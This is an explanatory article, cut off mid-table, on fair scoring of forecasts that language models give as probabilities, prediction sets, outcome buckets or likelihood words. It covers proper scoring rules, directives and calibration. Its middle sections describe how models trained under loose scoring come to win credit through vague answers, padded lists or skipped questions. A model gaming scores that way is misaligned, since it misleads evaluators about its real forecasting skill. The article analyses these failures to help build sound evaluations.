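# How to score language-model forecasts given as sets, buckets or likelihood words

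## The forms a forecast can take and what a fair score requires

Forecast evaluation, which meteorologists call verification, means comparing forecasts with what later happened and giving each a numerical score. Weather services were already debating how to do this before 1900. Researchers now do the same with large language models. They ask a model about elections, appointments, prices or matches whose results are not in its training data, and score the answers once the results are known. They then rank the models by their average score over many questions, and some developers also use that average as a training signal.

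Forecasts are hard to score because a good forecast can turn out wrong. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance may have judged that chance correctly even if the day stays dry. A score therefore has to account for how confident the forecaster was, and the form of the answer determines how much of that confidence a scorer can see.

### One belief, five answers

Take a question with four possible outcomes, A, B, C and D, exactly one of which will happen. They might be four candidates for one post. A model believes that A has a probability of 0.50, B 0.25, C 0.15 and D 0.10. It could report that belief in any of these ways:

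| Form | The answer | What a reader cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | A 0.50, B 0.25, C 0.15, D 0.10 | Nothing, as far as the four outcomes go |
| Single guess with a probability | A, 0.50 | How the other 0.50 divides among B, C and D |
| Prediction set | {A, B, C} | Which outcome is the favourite, and that the three together hold 0.90 |
| List of "plausible" outcomes | "A and B are plausible" | The probabilities, and how unlikely an outcome must be to drop off the list |
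| Likelihood tier for A | "Roughly even chance" (45 to 55%) | Where in the range A lies, and everything about B, C and D |

Language-model benchmarks use several of these forms. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) takes events from a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if something happens, and asks for a probability on every outcome. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses questions with no fixed list of outcomes, so it asks for one best guess and its probability. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) also lets the model name its own outcomes, but it allows several, with probabilities that sum to at most 1.

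A prediction set is a list of outcomes with no probability attached to each. It resembles a list of "plausible" outcomes, but the model builds it to meet a stated probability. For example, a model told to "Give the shortest list that you believe holds the answer with 90% probability" returns {A, B, C}. (Conformal prediction is a family of methods for building such sets from past errors.) A request for "plausible" outcomes sets no such target, so two models with identical beliefs can give different lists. A model that calls anything above 20% plausible will list A and B, and one that draws the line at 5% will list all four outcomes, A to D. A reader can't tell from these lists that the models' beliefs are the same.

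Likelihood tiers can also be confused with outcome buckets. A likelihood tier is a named range of probability for one event, such as "unlikely" for 20 to 45%. An outcome bucket is one range on an ordered scale of outcomes, such as "2nd to 3rd warmest March". Both appear as short ordered lists of labels, and weather services use both. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2022) gives rainfall bands divided at 50 and 100 millimetres as an example of buckets, and a "low", "medium" or "high" chance of lightning as an example of tiers. After a storm, a rain gauge shows which rainfall band was correct. Nothing shows which lightning tier was correct, because we observe only whether lightning struck, and one afternoon without lightning does not refute a "high" chance. A tier therefore has to be judged over many occasions, or with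 a score that treats it as a statement about probability. One sentence can contain both a tier and a bucket, as in "it is likely to be the 2nd or 3rd warmest March".

### Two scores for probabilities

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the Brier score. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, was worried about forecasters who tailored their forecasts to the scoring system. The score is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where the outcome that happened counts as 1 and each of the others as 0. A perfect forecast gets 0 and the worst possible one gets 2. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. Its best value is 0, and all other values are negative.

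The table below gives both scores for the belief in the example, an even spread of 0.25 on each outcome, and a forecast that puts all the probability on A. The last row gives the expected score, which weights each outcome's score by the model's own belief.

| What happens | Brier, belief as held | Brier, 0.25 each | Brier, all on A | Log, belief as held | Log, 0.25 each | Log, all on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
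| A | 0.345 | 0.750 | 0 | −0.693 | −1.386 | 0 |
| B | 0.845 | 0.750 | 2 | −1.386 | −1.386 | −∞ |
| C | 1.045 | 0.750 | 2 | −1.897 | −1.386 | −∞ |
| D | 1.145 | 0.750 | 2 | −2.303 | −1.386 | −∞ |
| Expected | 0.655 | 0.750 | 1.000 | −1.208 | −1.386 | −∞ |

The honest report has a better expected result than the even spread on both scores, but it can do worse on any one question. If C happens, for example, the even spread does better on both.

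Under the log score, a model that gives zero probability to the actual outcome even once has an average of minus infinity. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of replayable forecasting environments for language-model agents, therefore treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, which makes the lowest possible score on a question about −6.9. The drawback is that probabilities of 0.0005 and zero then get the same score.

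Anyone comparing published scores has to check their direction and scale first. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that the literature contains both higher-is-better and lower-is-better versions. Scale varies too. Brier summed the squared errors over all outcomes, while Yang and colleagues divide that sum by the number of outcomes, which would turn the 0.345 in the table into 0.086. For yes-or-no questions, many researchers square only the error on "yes". This halves Brier's figure, so always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 instead of 0.50.

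### Why honesty pays under the Brier score

A scoring rule is proper if no report gives a forecaster a better expected score than the probabilities it believes, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. The proof for the Brier score takes three steps. Let q be the believed probabilities and p the reported ones, with all sums over the outcomes.

1. If the outcome that happens had the reported probability p\*, the score is (1 − p\*)² plus the squares of the other reported probabilities. That equals 1 − 2p\* + Σp².
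2. Averaged over the forecaster's own belief, this becomes 1 − 2Σqp + Σp².
3. Adding and subtracting Σq² turns it into (1 − Σq²) + Σ(p − q)².

The first bracket does not depend on the report. The second sum is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so a report that differs from the belief adds exactly the squared distance between the two to the expected score. A model that inflates A to 0.70 and reports 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 for the rest adds 0.055. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the matching result for the logarithmic score, where the expected penalty for misreporting is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σq log(q/p), which is also zero only when p equals q.

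Some natural-looking rules fail to favor honest reports. If the score were just the probability given to the outcome that happened, the honest report would have an expected score of 0.345, and putting all the probability on A would raise it to 0.50. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's top choice was right, is proper but not strictly proper, because the honest report and the all-on-A report both have an expected accuracy of 50%. Yang and colleagues make the same point with an event whose true probability is 0.6. Forecasts of 0.6 and 1.0 have equal accuracy, but their expected Brier scores (in the yes-or-no version) are 0.24 and 0.40.

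A score for a single guess should reward the model both for naming the outcome it considers most likely and for stating its probability honestly. In *WorldReasoner*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) score multiple-choice answers by (1 − c)² if the chosen option is right and c² if it is wrong, where c is the stated confidence and lower is better. They call this a "reduced" rule because it leaves out the rest of the distribution. The rule rewards honest confidence in whichever option the model picks, but it can also reward picking an unlikely one. If the model gives A a probability of 0.50 and D, the least likely option, 0.10, naming A has an expected score of 0.25 and naming D has a better one of 0.09. Accuracy, which Chi and colleagues also report, would reveal this strategy. Chandak and colleagues prevent it with a rule that gives 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one,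 where higher is better. This subtracts the same penalty but adds a full point for being right, so naming A has an expected score of 0.25 and naming D only 0.01.

### Calibration, discrimination and skill

A Brier score mixes together several qualities that evaluators often want to see apart. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the events given 70%, about 70% should happen. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts forecasts into bins by stated probability and averages the gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency in each bin. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. Its usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5.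 (In *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which uses multiple-choice questions, the same name covers a comparison between the model's confidence in its right answers and in its wrong ones.)

A forecaster can have either calibration or discrimination without much of the other. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained on only half of the occasions when the stated chance was 80% or more, and on 7% of those when it was below 20%. Those forecasters could tell wet days from dry ones but were badly overconfident. By contrast, a forecaster who always gives the base rate, the long-run frequency of the event, has excellent calibration but no discrimination.

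The base rate is also the usual baseline for comparing forecasts, because raw scores depend heavily on how hard the questions were. A skill score measures a forecast against a named baseline. For the Brier score, it is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the baseline's, so 1 is perfect, 0 matches the baseline and a negative value is worse than the baseline. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested models on 965 yes-or-no questions, 28.5% of which resolved to yes, compared with 27.0% of their training questions. Always answering 27% would have given a Brier score of about 0.204 on the test. Their untrained model scored 0.186 and their best trained model 0.165. The corresponding skill scores are roughly 0.09 and 0.19, which are proportionally further apart than the raw scores.

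Taking the baseline from earlier data matters because, as Gneiting and Raftery warn, skill scores are generally improper even when the score they are built on is proper. This happens when the baseline comes from the same outcomes being forecast, though for the Brier score the problem shrinks as the number of forecasts grows. If the baseline comes from separate data, the denominator is a constant and the skill score stays proper, as Jolliffe and Stephenson explain in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*.

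The choice among strictly proper rules also matters. Turtel and colleagues trained the same model under five such rules and got somewhat different forecasters. Training on the logarithmic score gave the lowest calibration error (0.043, against 0.057 for Brier training), while training on the Brier score gave the highest AUC (0.751 against 0.741). The main comparison used one training run per rule, so these small gaps may be due to chance. Calibration error was much higher, at 0.095, under a rule that concentrates on probabilities near 50%, not far below the untrained model's 0.110.

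### Directives, for answers that are not probabilities

Propriety as defined so far applies only to reported probabilities. Scoring a set, a bucket or a tier also requires a directive, which is a stated rule for turning a belief into an answer. A score is consistent with a directive if a forecaster gets the best expected score by following it, whatever the forecaster believes. Allan Murphy and Harald Daan introduced the idea in meteorology in 1985, with the example "forecast the mean", for which squared error is a consistent score. Absolute error is consistent with the directive "forecast the median".

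Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows what can happen when the score doesn't match the quantity being forecast. He simulated a volatile asset price and three forecasters. The statistician knows the process that generates the price and reports its true mean each day. The optimist always says 5, and the pessimist always says 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the statistician wins easily on squared error (5.07, against 22.73 for the optimist and 7.61 for the pessimist). But the pessimist narrowly wins on absolute error, 0.96 to the statistician's 0.97, and the optimist wins on error relative to the forecast. The statistician loses on these two scores because the mean is not the best forecast under either.

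Directives work equally well for categories. In the simplest case that Taggart and colleagues treat, a forecaster either issues a warning or does not. Suppose the penalty is 0.7 for a missed event and 0.3 for a false alarm. If the event has probability p, the expected penalty is 0.3 × (1 − p) for warning and 0.7 × p for not warning, so warning has the lower expected penalty exactly when p is above 0.30. These penalties are consistent with the directive "warn if the probability exceeds 30%" and with no other threshold.

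Gneiting proves that any consistent score becomes a proper scoring rule when an evaluator applies the directive to the forecaster's full distribution and scores the result. The resulting rule is usually not strictly proper, because many beliefs lead to the same answer. For example, probabilities of 0.35 and 0.95 both produce a warning, so they receive the same score.

### Four tests of a fair score

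A fair score should make honest reporting the model's best strategy. Probability forecasts therefore need a strictly proper scoring rule. For any other form, the model must be given a directive that states what to report, and the score must be consistent with that directive. A request for "plausible" outcomes with no threshold fails this requirement, however the answers are scored.

A fair score should not reward vagueness in itself. A forecaster who believes something definite should not gain by adding outcomes to a list, widening a range or retreating to a middle tier. Chi and colleagues count an interval as correct whenever it contains the true number, whatever its width, so that part of their accuracy figure fails this test. The test does not require every uninformed answer to get the same score, which Jolliffe and Stephenson prove is impossible for yes-or-no questions under any proper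 score that averages over individual forecasts. In the example, putting 0.25 on every outcome has a better expected Brier score than certainty about A, which seems right, since the model is far from certain about A.

The evaluator should fix the rule, and tell the forecaster, before anyone knows the outcomes. Taggart and colleagues describe a target under which the effective penalty for a miss changes during the year. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology aims each year to warn of at least 70% of dangerous fire-weather events in each region, with false alarms making up no more than 40% of its warnings. A forecaster who nears the end of the year with plenty of detections but too many false alarms would best meet the target by warning only when the danger is almost certain, which could leave people in the path of a fire without a warning.

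Finally, forecasters who answer in different forms should be comparable. Suppose one model gives the full distribution, another gives {A, B, C}, a third says "roughly even chance", and A happens. The first has a Brier score of 0.345. The other two have no score until somebody decides what probabilities their answers stand for, and that decision can determine how the models rank. Chi and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving questions about quantities and dates out of their Brier and logarithmic scores, so accuracy is the only outcome measure that covers all their questions.

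## How vague answers come to be counted as successes

A forecaster who knows nothing about the future can still build a good record if the scoring accepts vague enough answers. No one has to be dishonest for this to happen. A language model trained with such scoring learns to give the answers that earn high scores, and an evaluator may publish the model's results in good faith.

### Naming more outcomes

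Hit counting gives full credit whenever the answer includes the true outcome. The model in the earlier example gives A a probability of 0.50, B 0.25, C 0.15 and D 0.10. If these probabilities are well calibrated, the model will be right half the time on questions like this when it names only A. Naming B as well raises its hit rate to 75%, and naming all four raises it to 100%, which takes no forecasting skill.

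To judge a hit rate, a reader needs to know how often a random list of the same length would include the actual outcome. A list of k outcomes drawn at random from n has a k/n chance of including any given outcome, so its expected hit rate is k/n even if some outcomes were far more likely than others. The table compares the model's best list of each length with this baseline.

| Answer | Expected hit rate | Random list of that length | Gain over chance | Gain ÷ largest possible gain |
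|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 50% | 25% | 25 points | 0.33 |
| {A, B} | 75% | 50% | 25 points | 0.50 |
| {A, B, C} | 90% | 75% | 15 points | 0.60 |
| {A, B, C, D} | 100% | 100% | 0 points | Undefined |

The last two columns both correct for chance, but they rank the sets differently. Subtracting the baseline puts {A, B, C} below {A} and gives zero to a set that names every outcome. Dividing that difference by the largest possible gain, as some agreement statistics do, puts {A, B, C} on top, so adding outcomes to the list still raises the score until the last one goes in.

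When questions have different numbers of options, the evaluator has to calculate k/n for each question and then average the results. Suppose half the questions have two options, half have ten, and a model always names two. Random lists would score 100% on the two-option questions and 20% on the ten-option questions, or 60% overall. Dividing the average list length (2) by the average number of options (6) gives a baseline of only 33%, so a model that scored 60% by guessing at random would look skilled.

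Even a correctly calculated baseline of k/n can be too easy to beat. If the incumbent wins 60% of four-way contests, a forecaster who always names the incumbent and one random rival will be right 73% of the time, against a baseline of 50%. The forecaster can do this using only that past win rate, without judging any particular contest. When a question has no fixed list of outcomes, there is no n from which to calculate the baseline, and each extra name can only improve the hit rate.

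Numerical ranges have the same weakness, since a wider range is more likely to contain the result. People grading forecasts tend to overlook this. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, told 248 Americans about two geologists who had predicted how far a flood would spread. One gave 4 to 7 km with 50% probability, and the other gave 2 to 9 km with 90% probability. Both forecasts fit a single bell curve centered on 5.5 km with a standard deviation of about 2.2 km, so the geologists could have held the same belief. Participants then learned that the water had reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, depending on their group. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct), they rated the wide range 6.06 on average and the narrow one 3.17.

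In another of the experiments, with 170 Norwegian students, the flood reached 8 km. Students rated a forecast of 2 to 8 km, most likely 5, as more correct than a forecast of 5 to 7 km, most likely 6, even though the narrower forecast had the closer central estimate. Before an outcome is known, though, narrow ranges impress people. When Teigen and colleagues asked about two forecasts of a lava flow, 88% of participants thought the geologist with the narrower range was more certain, and 87% thought this geologist had the more advanced prediction models.

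The sign of this problem in published results is a hit rate or coverage figure reported without the average list length or range width. Coverage of 90% proves little by itself, because a model can reach it by listing every outcome on nine questions out of ten and nothing on the tenth. A related randomizing trick can make conformal prediction sets look shorter on average.

### "Possible" and "plausible"

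If a forecaster calls an event "possible", neither outcome contradicts the forecast. Suppose a forecaster calls 100 events possible and 35 of them happen. An evaluator who counts those 35 as successes and ignores the other 65 will record no failures, and the same would be true if only 5 had happened. If the forecaster calls every event possible, the word also gives readers no reason to change their own estimates, because they would have heard it whether or not the event was going to happen.

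A probability threshold gives "plausible" a definite meaning, but a low threshold still lets many outcomes qualify. The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't sum to more than 1, so at most five outcomes can have a probability of 20% or more. The limit rises to twenty outcomes at 5% and a hundred at 1%. A model that has to choose its own threshold can therefore justify a list of almost any length.

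People often give words such as "possible" more credit than they deserve. In a lecture looking back on his research, *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, Teigen (2025) describes a comparison of two economic forecasters. One thought it "possible" that the oil price would reach 20 dollars in October, and the other thought it "not quite certain". Two-thirds of one group of participants thought the "not quite certain" forecaster had the higher probability in mind. A second group learned that the price had reached 20 dollars, and two-thirds of them thought the "possible" forecaster was more right. If "not quite certain" stood for 70% and "possible" for 40%, the yes-or-no Brier scores would be 0.09 and 0.36, so most of the second group preferred the forecast with the worse score.

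Teigen offers this as an illustration and gives no group sizes, but other experiments support the same conclusion. *Verbal probabilities* (Teigen and Brun, 2003) compared positive phrases such as "possible" with negative ones such as "doubtful". When the event happened, people rated the positive phrases as more correct, even where they thought both kinds conveyed the same probability.

Even when a forecast is a number, its wording can affect whether people count it as a success. In *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions*, Yeung (2014) asked 112 Americans to judge a student's prediction about a football game that University B went on to win. Half read that B had a 30% chance of winning, and half that A had a 70% chance. The two forecasts are equivalent and get the same yes-or-no Brier score, 0.49. Of those who read the version about B, 21% called it wrong, compared with 52% of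 those who read the version about A. A repeat with 75 participants in Beijing found a similar gap in accuracy ratings, but the gap in right-or-wrong verdicts was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Forecasts that use the word "can" are even easier to count as correct. Teigen and colleagues told 195 students that experts expected a lake to rise by 20 to 60 cm, and asked them to complete the sentence "The water level can rise by … cm". Most (79%) wrote 60, the top of the range. Those students then rated the forecast as fairly correct even when the lake rose by 70 cm.

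Speakers also use "possible" for outcomes that are quite unlikely. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) describes earlier studies in which people used the word for outcomes with a frequency of only 5 to 10%, although listeners typically take it to mean about 50%. A forecaster who says "possible" can therefore claim to have meant 50% if the event happens and 5 to 10% if it doesn't.

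A reader can check whether a published result counts vague answers as successes by looking in the prompt or scoring guide for an outcome that would have counted as a failure. If there isn't one, the successes are not evidence of skill.

### Tiers that look calibrated

Suppose a model calls every event in a test "unlikely (20 to 45%)", and 35% of the events happen. The observed frequency lies inside the tier, so the forecasts pass a tier-by-tier calibration check even though they don't distinguish any event from any other.

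Suppose that half of those events had a 10% chance of happening and half had a 60% chance, which also averages 35%. A second model reports the correct probability for each event. Both models pass the calibration check, but other measures clearly distinguish them. The table counts the first model's "unlikely" as 35%, the most generous single reading.

| | Always "unlikely" | 10% or 60%, as appropriate |
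|---|---|---|
| Calibrated by tier | Yes | Yes |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Brier score (yes-or-no version) | 0.228 | 0.165 |
| Skill against the base rate | 0 | 0.27 |

A wide tier can also hide poor calibration. Suppose each event in a set has a 21% chance of happening, but a forecaster believes the chance is 44% and writes "unlikely". If 21% of the events happen, the forecaster passes the check because that rate falls within the tier. Had the forecaster written 44%, the expected Brier score would have been 0.219, against 0.166 for someone who wrote 21%. The tier therefore hides an error of 23 percentage points, in addition to losing the accuracy that any rounding loses.

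That error could easily change a decision. In the earlier warning example, the penalty is 0.7 for a missed event and 0.3 for a false alarm, so warning makes sense when the event's chance is above 30%. A forecaster who believes the chance is 44% will warn. But if the true chance is 21%, the expected penalty is 0.237 for warning and 0.147 for staying silent.

Small samples make the check weaker still. With 20 events in the "unlikely" tier, which covers 20 to 45%, the forecaster passes if 4 to 9 of them occur. Even if each event had a 60% chance, the forecaster would pass about one time in eight.

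Readers should look at how many forecasts fall in each tier. Good calibration is weak evidence of skill if nearly all the forecasts are in one tier, or if events in higher tiers happen hardly more often than events in lower ones. A paper that reports calibration but neither AUC nor a skill score leaves open whether its forecasts have skill.

### Definitions that arrive after the result

A vague word can improve a forecaster's score even more if the forecaster defines it after the outcomes are known. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and language models express doubt, cites studies in which "possible" stood for probabilities from 17% to 89%. Suppose a forecaster calls every event "possible" and 35% of them happen. If the forecaster later claims to have meant 89% for the events that happened and 17% for the rest, the average yes-or-no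 Brier score is 0.023. An honest forecaster who knew only the base rate would get 0.228, and the well-informed model in the table above got 0.165.

There is evidence that people stretch the meaning of vague probability phrases when they have a motive. Piercey (2009), in *Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment*, ran an experiment in an accounting setting, where people often want to reach a particular conclusion. He predicted that someone who had chosen an optimistic phrase, such as "somewhat possible", would keep open the option of giving it a broader but related meaning if things went badly. The results supported this. Verbal assessments were also more biased than numerical ones, yet people considered them easier to justify. Piercey's 2006 dissertation, *Somewhat Possible or Substantial Doubt?*, reports that auditors' verbal risk assessments were likewise more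 biased but seemed easier to justify.

An evaluator can also set the boundaries of an outcome bucket after seeing the outcome. A forecast that this March will be "among the warmest" doesn't specify a cutoff. In a 50-year record with no trend, any given March has a 6% chance of being in the top three and a 20% chance of being in the top ten. If this March ranks eighth and the evaluator then chooses "top ten", the forecast counts as a success under a rule that was more than three times as likely to be met by chance as "top three".

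In language-model evaluations, this problem arises with free-text answers, which evaluators often grade by answer matching. A second language model judges whether the answer means the same as the true outcome. If the answer was "a senior figure in the ruling party" and the finance minister got the job, the grading model has to decide how specific the answer needed to be when its prompt already contains the result.

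The best protection against counting vague answers as successes is to have definitions and matching rules dated before the outcomes. If a paper has none, a reader with the individual answers can rescore them using a slightly different boundary and see whether the ranking of models changes. A changed ranking is a warning sign, and so are boundaries that vary from question to question without explanation.

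### Questions that drop out

Some evaluations score only the questions to which a model gave a definite answer. Suppose model X gives a definite answer to 40 questions out of 100 and replies "too early to say" to the rest, while model Y gives a definite answer to all of them.

| | The 40 questions X answered | The other 60 | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 32 right (80%) | No definite answer | 80% |
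| Model Y | 36 right (90%) | 24 right (40%) | 60% |

Model Y did better than Model X on every question set where a comparison is possible, but its reported accuracy is 20 percentage points lower because it includes the hard questions, which Model X did not answer. If Model X had answered every question, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 32% to 92%.

Readers can spot this problem when fewer questions were scored than asked, or when the number scored differs between models. They can work out the worst and best cases, as above, or ask for results on the questions that all the models answered.

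Evaluators can let a model decline to answer if they set the penalty in advance. For yes-or-no questions, a simple method is to use the base rate as the forecast wherever an answer is missing. If X had a Brier score of 0.10 on the 40 questions it answered and the base rate on the other 60 was 35%, its overall score would be about 0.18.

### Does a vague word protect a reputation?

Forecasters sometimes choose words over numbers in the hope of avoiding blame. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark tested how a forecaster's credibility changes when an "unlikely" event happens. In their first experiment, 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast of the chance that lava would reach 3.5 km. Each group saw the chance given as "unlikely", "20% likelihood", or both, in one order or the other. Participants rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness on five-point scales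 before and after learning that the lava had gone beyond 3.5 km.

Credibility fell in every group, most for "unlikely" and least for "20% likelihood". Adding the number in brackets after the word did not help much, since "unlikely (20% likelihood)" lost significantly more credibility than the number alone. A second experiment, with 243 people and stories about fires and floods, added the range "10–30% likelihood". The range lost no more credibility than the single number, and both lost less than "unlikely". In a third experiment, with 246 people, Jenkins and colleagues found no significant difference between that range, a narrower one of 15 to 25%, and the single number. Wording made no overall difference to whether participants would evacuate a city or how much they would pay for insurance.

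These experiments covered only cases where the unlikely event happened. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, also tested unlikely events that didn't happen and events forecast as likely, using a financial adviser's forecast of whether a stock would rise. They ran the experiment with 258 people and repeated it with 601. When a rise was forecast as unlikely but happened, the adviser who had given a number again kept more credibility than the one who had said "unlikely". When the stock didn't rise, the adviser who had said "unlikely" kept more credibility. For "likely" and its numerical equivalent, the wording made no difference.

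In the larger experiment, giving a number had an advantage of 0.80 standard deviations over saying "unlikely" when the unlikely event happened, and saying "unlikely" had an advantage of 0.46 when it didn't. If such events happen one time in four, the word has an average advantage of about 0.15 standard deviations (0.75 × 0.46 − 0.25 × 0.80). This is a rough calculation from one-off scenarios, but it suggests that a forecaster who cares mainly about reputation might still do better with "unlikely".

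Collins and Mandel attribute the pattern to the advice people read into a forecast. "Unlikely" sounds like a recommendation not to buy, and people credit or blame the adviser for that recommendation. The forecast's absolute error, meaning the distance between its probability and the result (1 or 0), correlated with credibility at −0.40 for numerical forecasts and −0.26 for verbal ones. But both correlations fell to almost zero (0.04 and −0.03) once the analysis accounted for how clear the implied advice was and whether it had turned out well. An evaluator who only asks people whether a forecast was right may therefore learn more about its wording than its accuracy.

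### What can be said for vague answers

Vague answers have advantages. They are quick to give, and people can rarely calculate an exact probability for the things they talk about. Ulmer and colleagues add that a number can seem more precise than the evidence supports, and that imprecise words can suit a topic when no precise probability is available. They also cite a test from March 2025 in which ChatGPT misidentified news articles 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its answers. A scoring system that penalized all hedging could encourage more unhedged errors.

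Even after the arithmetic, speed is still a reason to allow short answers, but it isn't a reason to leave them undefined. Writing "unlikely" takes no longer when the instructions define it as 20 to 45%.

Doubt about the evidence is a harder case. Suppose a forecaster can't tell whether the chance of an event is 10% or 30%, and finds the two equally believable. The forecaster's overall probability is then 20%, and reporting it gives an expected yes-or-no Brier score of 0.16. Reporting either 10% or 30% would make it 0.17, so doubt about a probability is no reason to withhold a number. But a single figure doesn't show how much evidence is behind it, and a forecaster with little evidence should expect to revise it more when news arrives. A range given alongside the number can convey this, and in the experiments by Jenkins and colleagues, a range reduced the forecaster's credibility no more than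 a single figure did.

Some defenders of vagueness also worry about how numbers affect the people who use them. Friedman and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this in survey experiments with national security professionals. Decision makers who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information, the opposite of what critics of numbers had feared. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, having to use numbers increased their overconfidence, especially among the weaker forecasters.

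That last finding is a drawback of asking for numbers, and no scoring rule removes it directly. But scoring the numbers lets an evaluator see which forecasters are overconfident and by how much, and Friedman and colleagues think training may be able to correct the bias. Their experiments involved people, so they don't show whether language models also become more overconfident when they have to give a number.

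## Scoring a set of outcomes that carries no probabilities

Counting hits favors longer lists because adding an outcome never lowers the score. A fair score for a prediction set has to penalize length. It can either give less credit for a correct answer as the list grows or subtract a fixed amount for every outcome on the list.

### Dividing the credit

Discounted accuracy gives a set of m outcomes 1/m of a point if the set contains the true outcome, and nothing otherwise. In the running example (A 0.50, B 0.25, C 0.15, D 0.10), {A} has an expected score of 0.50. The set {A, B} contains the true outcome 75% of the time but scores only half a point when it does, so its expected score is 0.375. Adding C lowers the expected score to 0.30, and adding D lowers it to 0.25.

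Each of these figures is the average probability of the outcomes in the set. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so no set has a higher figure than the best single guess, and a set ties with that guess only if all its outcomes are equally likely. Discounted accuracy is therefore consistent with the directive "name the most likely outcome". An evaluator can use it to score sets, but it gives a model with definite beliefs no incentive to answer with a set.

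*Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2011) justifies the figure of 1/m with a betting argument. (A credal classifier is a program that uses a range of probabilities and returns several categories when it cannot rank them.) Suppose a bookmaker takes bets only on single outcomes. A forecaster with a set of m outcomes can pick one of them at random, and if the set contains the truth, this bet wins with probability 1/m whichever member is true. No other way of picking guarantees as high a probability, so the set's guaranteed value is 1/m. The argument assumes that the forecaster cannot rank the members. The model in the example can rank them, because it gives A twice the probability of B, but its answer {A, B} leaves that information out.

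### The two doctors

Zaffalon and colleagues also saw a case for giving sets a score above 1/m. Corani and Antonucci (2012), in *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients*, illustrate it with two doctors who must decide whether patients are healthy or ill. One picks a diagnosis at random, and the other always answers "healthy or ill". If the hospital's income is proportional to discounted accuracy, each doctor brings in an average of 0.5 per patient. But the guessing doctor brings in either 1 or 0, while the undecided doctor always brings in 0.5 and so, as Zaffalon and colleagues put it, "delivers what he promises". A manager who dislikes risk will prefer the undecided doctor.

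To reflect this preference, they pass the discounted accuracy through a curve that leaves 0 and 1 unchanged but raises the values in between. They consider anything from 0.6 to 0.8 reasonable for a correct pair. Corani and Antonucci use two curves, which pay 0.65 and 0.80 for a correct pair. With x = 1/m, the formulas are 1.6x − 0.6x² for the 0.65 version and 2.2x − 1.2x² for the 0.80 version. (Their paper prints the two formulas with the labels swapped, so anyone copying them should check the value at x = 0.5.)

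| Answer | Chance of containing the truth | Expected score, 1/m | Expected score, 0.65 version | Expected score, 0.80 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| {A, B} | 75% | 0.375 | 0.4875 | 0.600 |
| {A, B, C} | 90% | 0.300 | 0.420 | 0.540 |
| {A, B, C, D} | 100% | 0.250 | 0.3625 | 0.475 |

The model should answer {A} under the 0.65 version and {A, B} under the 0.80 version, although its beliefs are the same. Adding a second outcome to a single guess raises the expected score if its probability is more than 54% of the favorite's under the 0.65 version, or more than 25% under the 0.80 version. B is half as likely as A, so it falls between the two thresholds.

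The choice of how much credit to give a set can also decide which of two forecasting systems scores higher. Zaffalon and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier, which always names one category, with a credal version on a standard data set with two categories. On the cases where the credal version named both, the ordinary one was right 59 to 65% of the time, depending on how much training data it had. The credal version came out slightly ahead when naming both categories scored 0.65, but it would have fallen slightly behind at 0.60.

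The argument from risk also weakens as the number of forecasts grows. Zaffalon and colleagues contrast a patient, who cares about one diagnosis, with an online trader, who can accept a loss on one trade if the day's total is good. Under their formula, with two possible diagnoses and a logarithmic utility function, the undecided doctor's advantage is largest after two patients and falls to about a thirteenth of that after 100. A benchmark that averages hundreds of questions is closer to the trader's case, so dislike of risk is a weak reason to give sets extra credit there. It is a better reason when someone will act on a single forecast.

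### A price for each outcome

The alternative is to penalize each outcome in the set by a fixed amount. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (Zhang and Bates, 2026) uses a loss, where lower is better, equal to the number of outcomes in the set, plus 1/λ if the set doesn't contain the true outcome. The evaluator chooses λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, a miss adds 5 to the loss.

A forecaster can find the best set by considering one outcome at a time. Listing an outcome with probability p always adds 1 to the loss. Omitting it adds 1/λ with probability p, an expected loss of p/λ. Listing it therefore gives a lower expected loss exactly when p is greater than λ, and both choices give the same expected loss when p = λ.

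| Answer | Price of the list | Expected penalty for a miss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outcomes | 0 | 5 × 1.00 = 5.00 | 5.00 |
| {A} | 1 | 5 × 0.50 = 2.50 | 3.50 |
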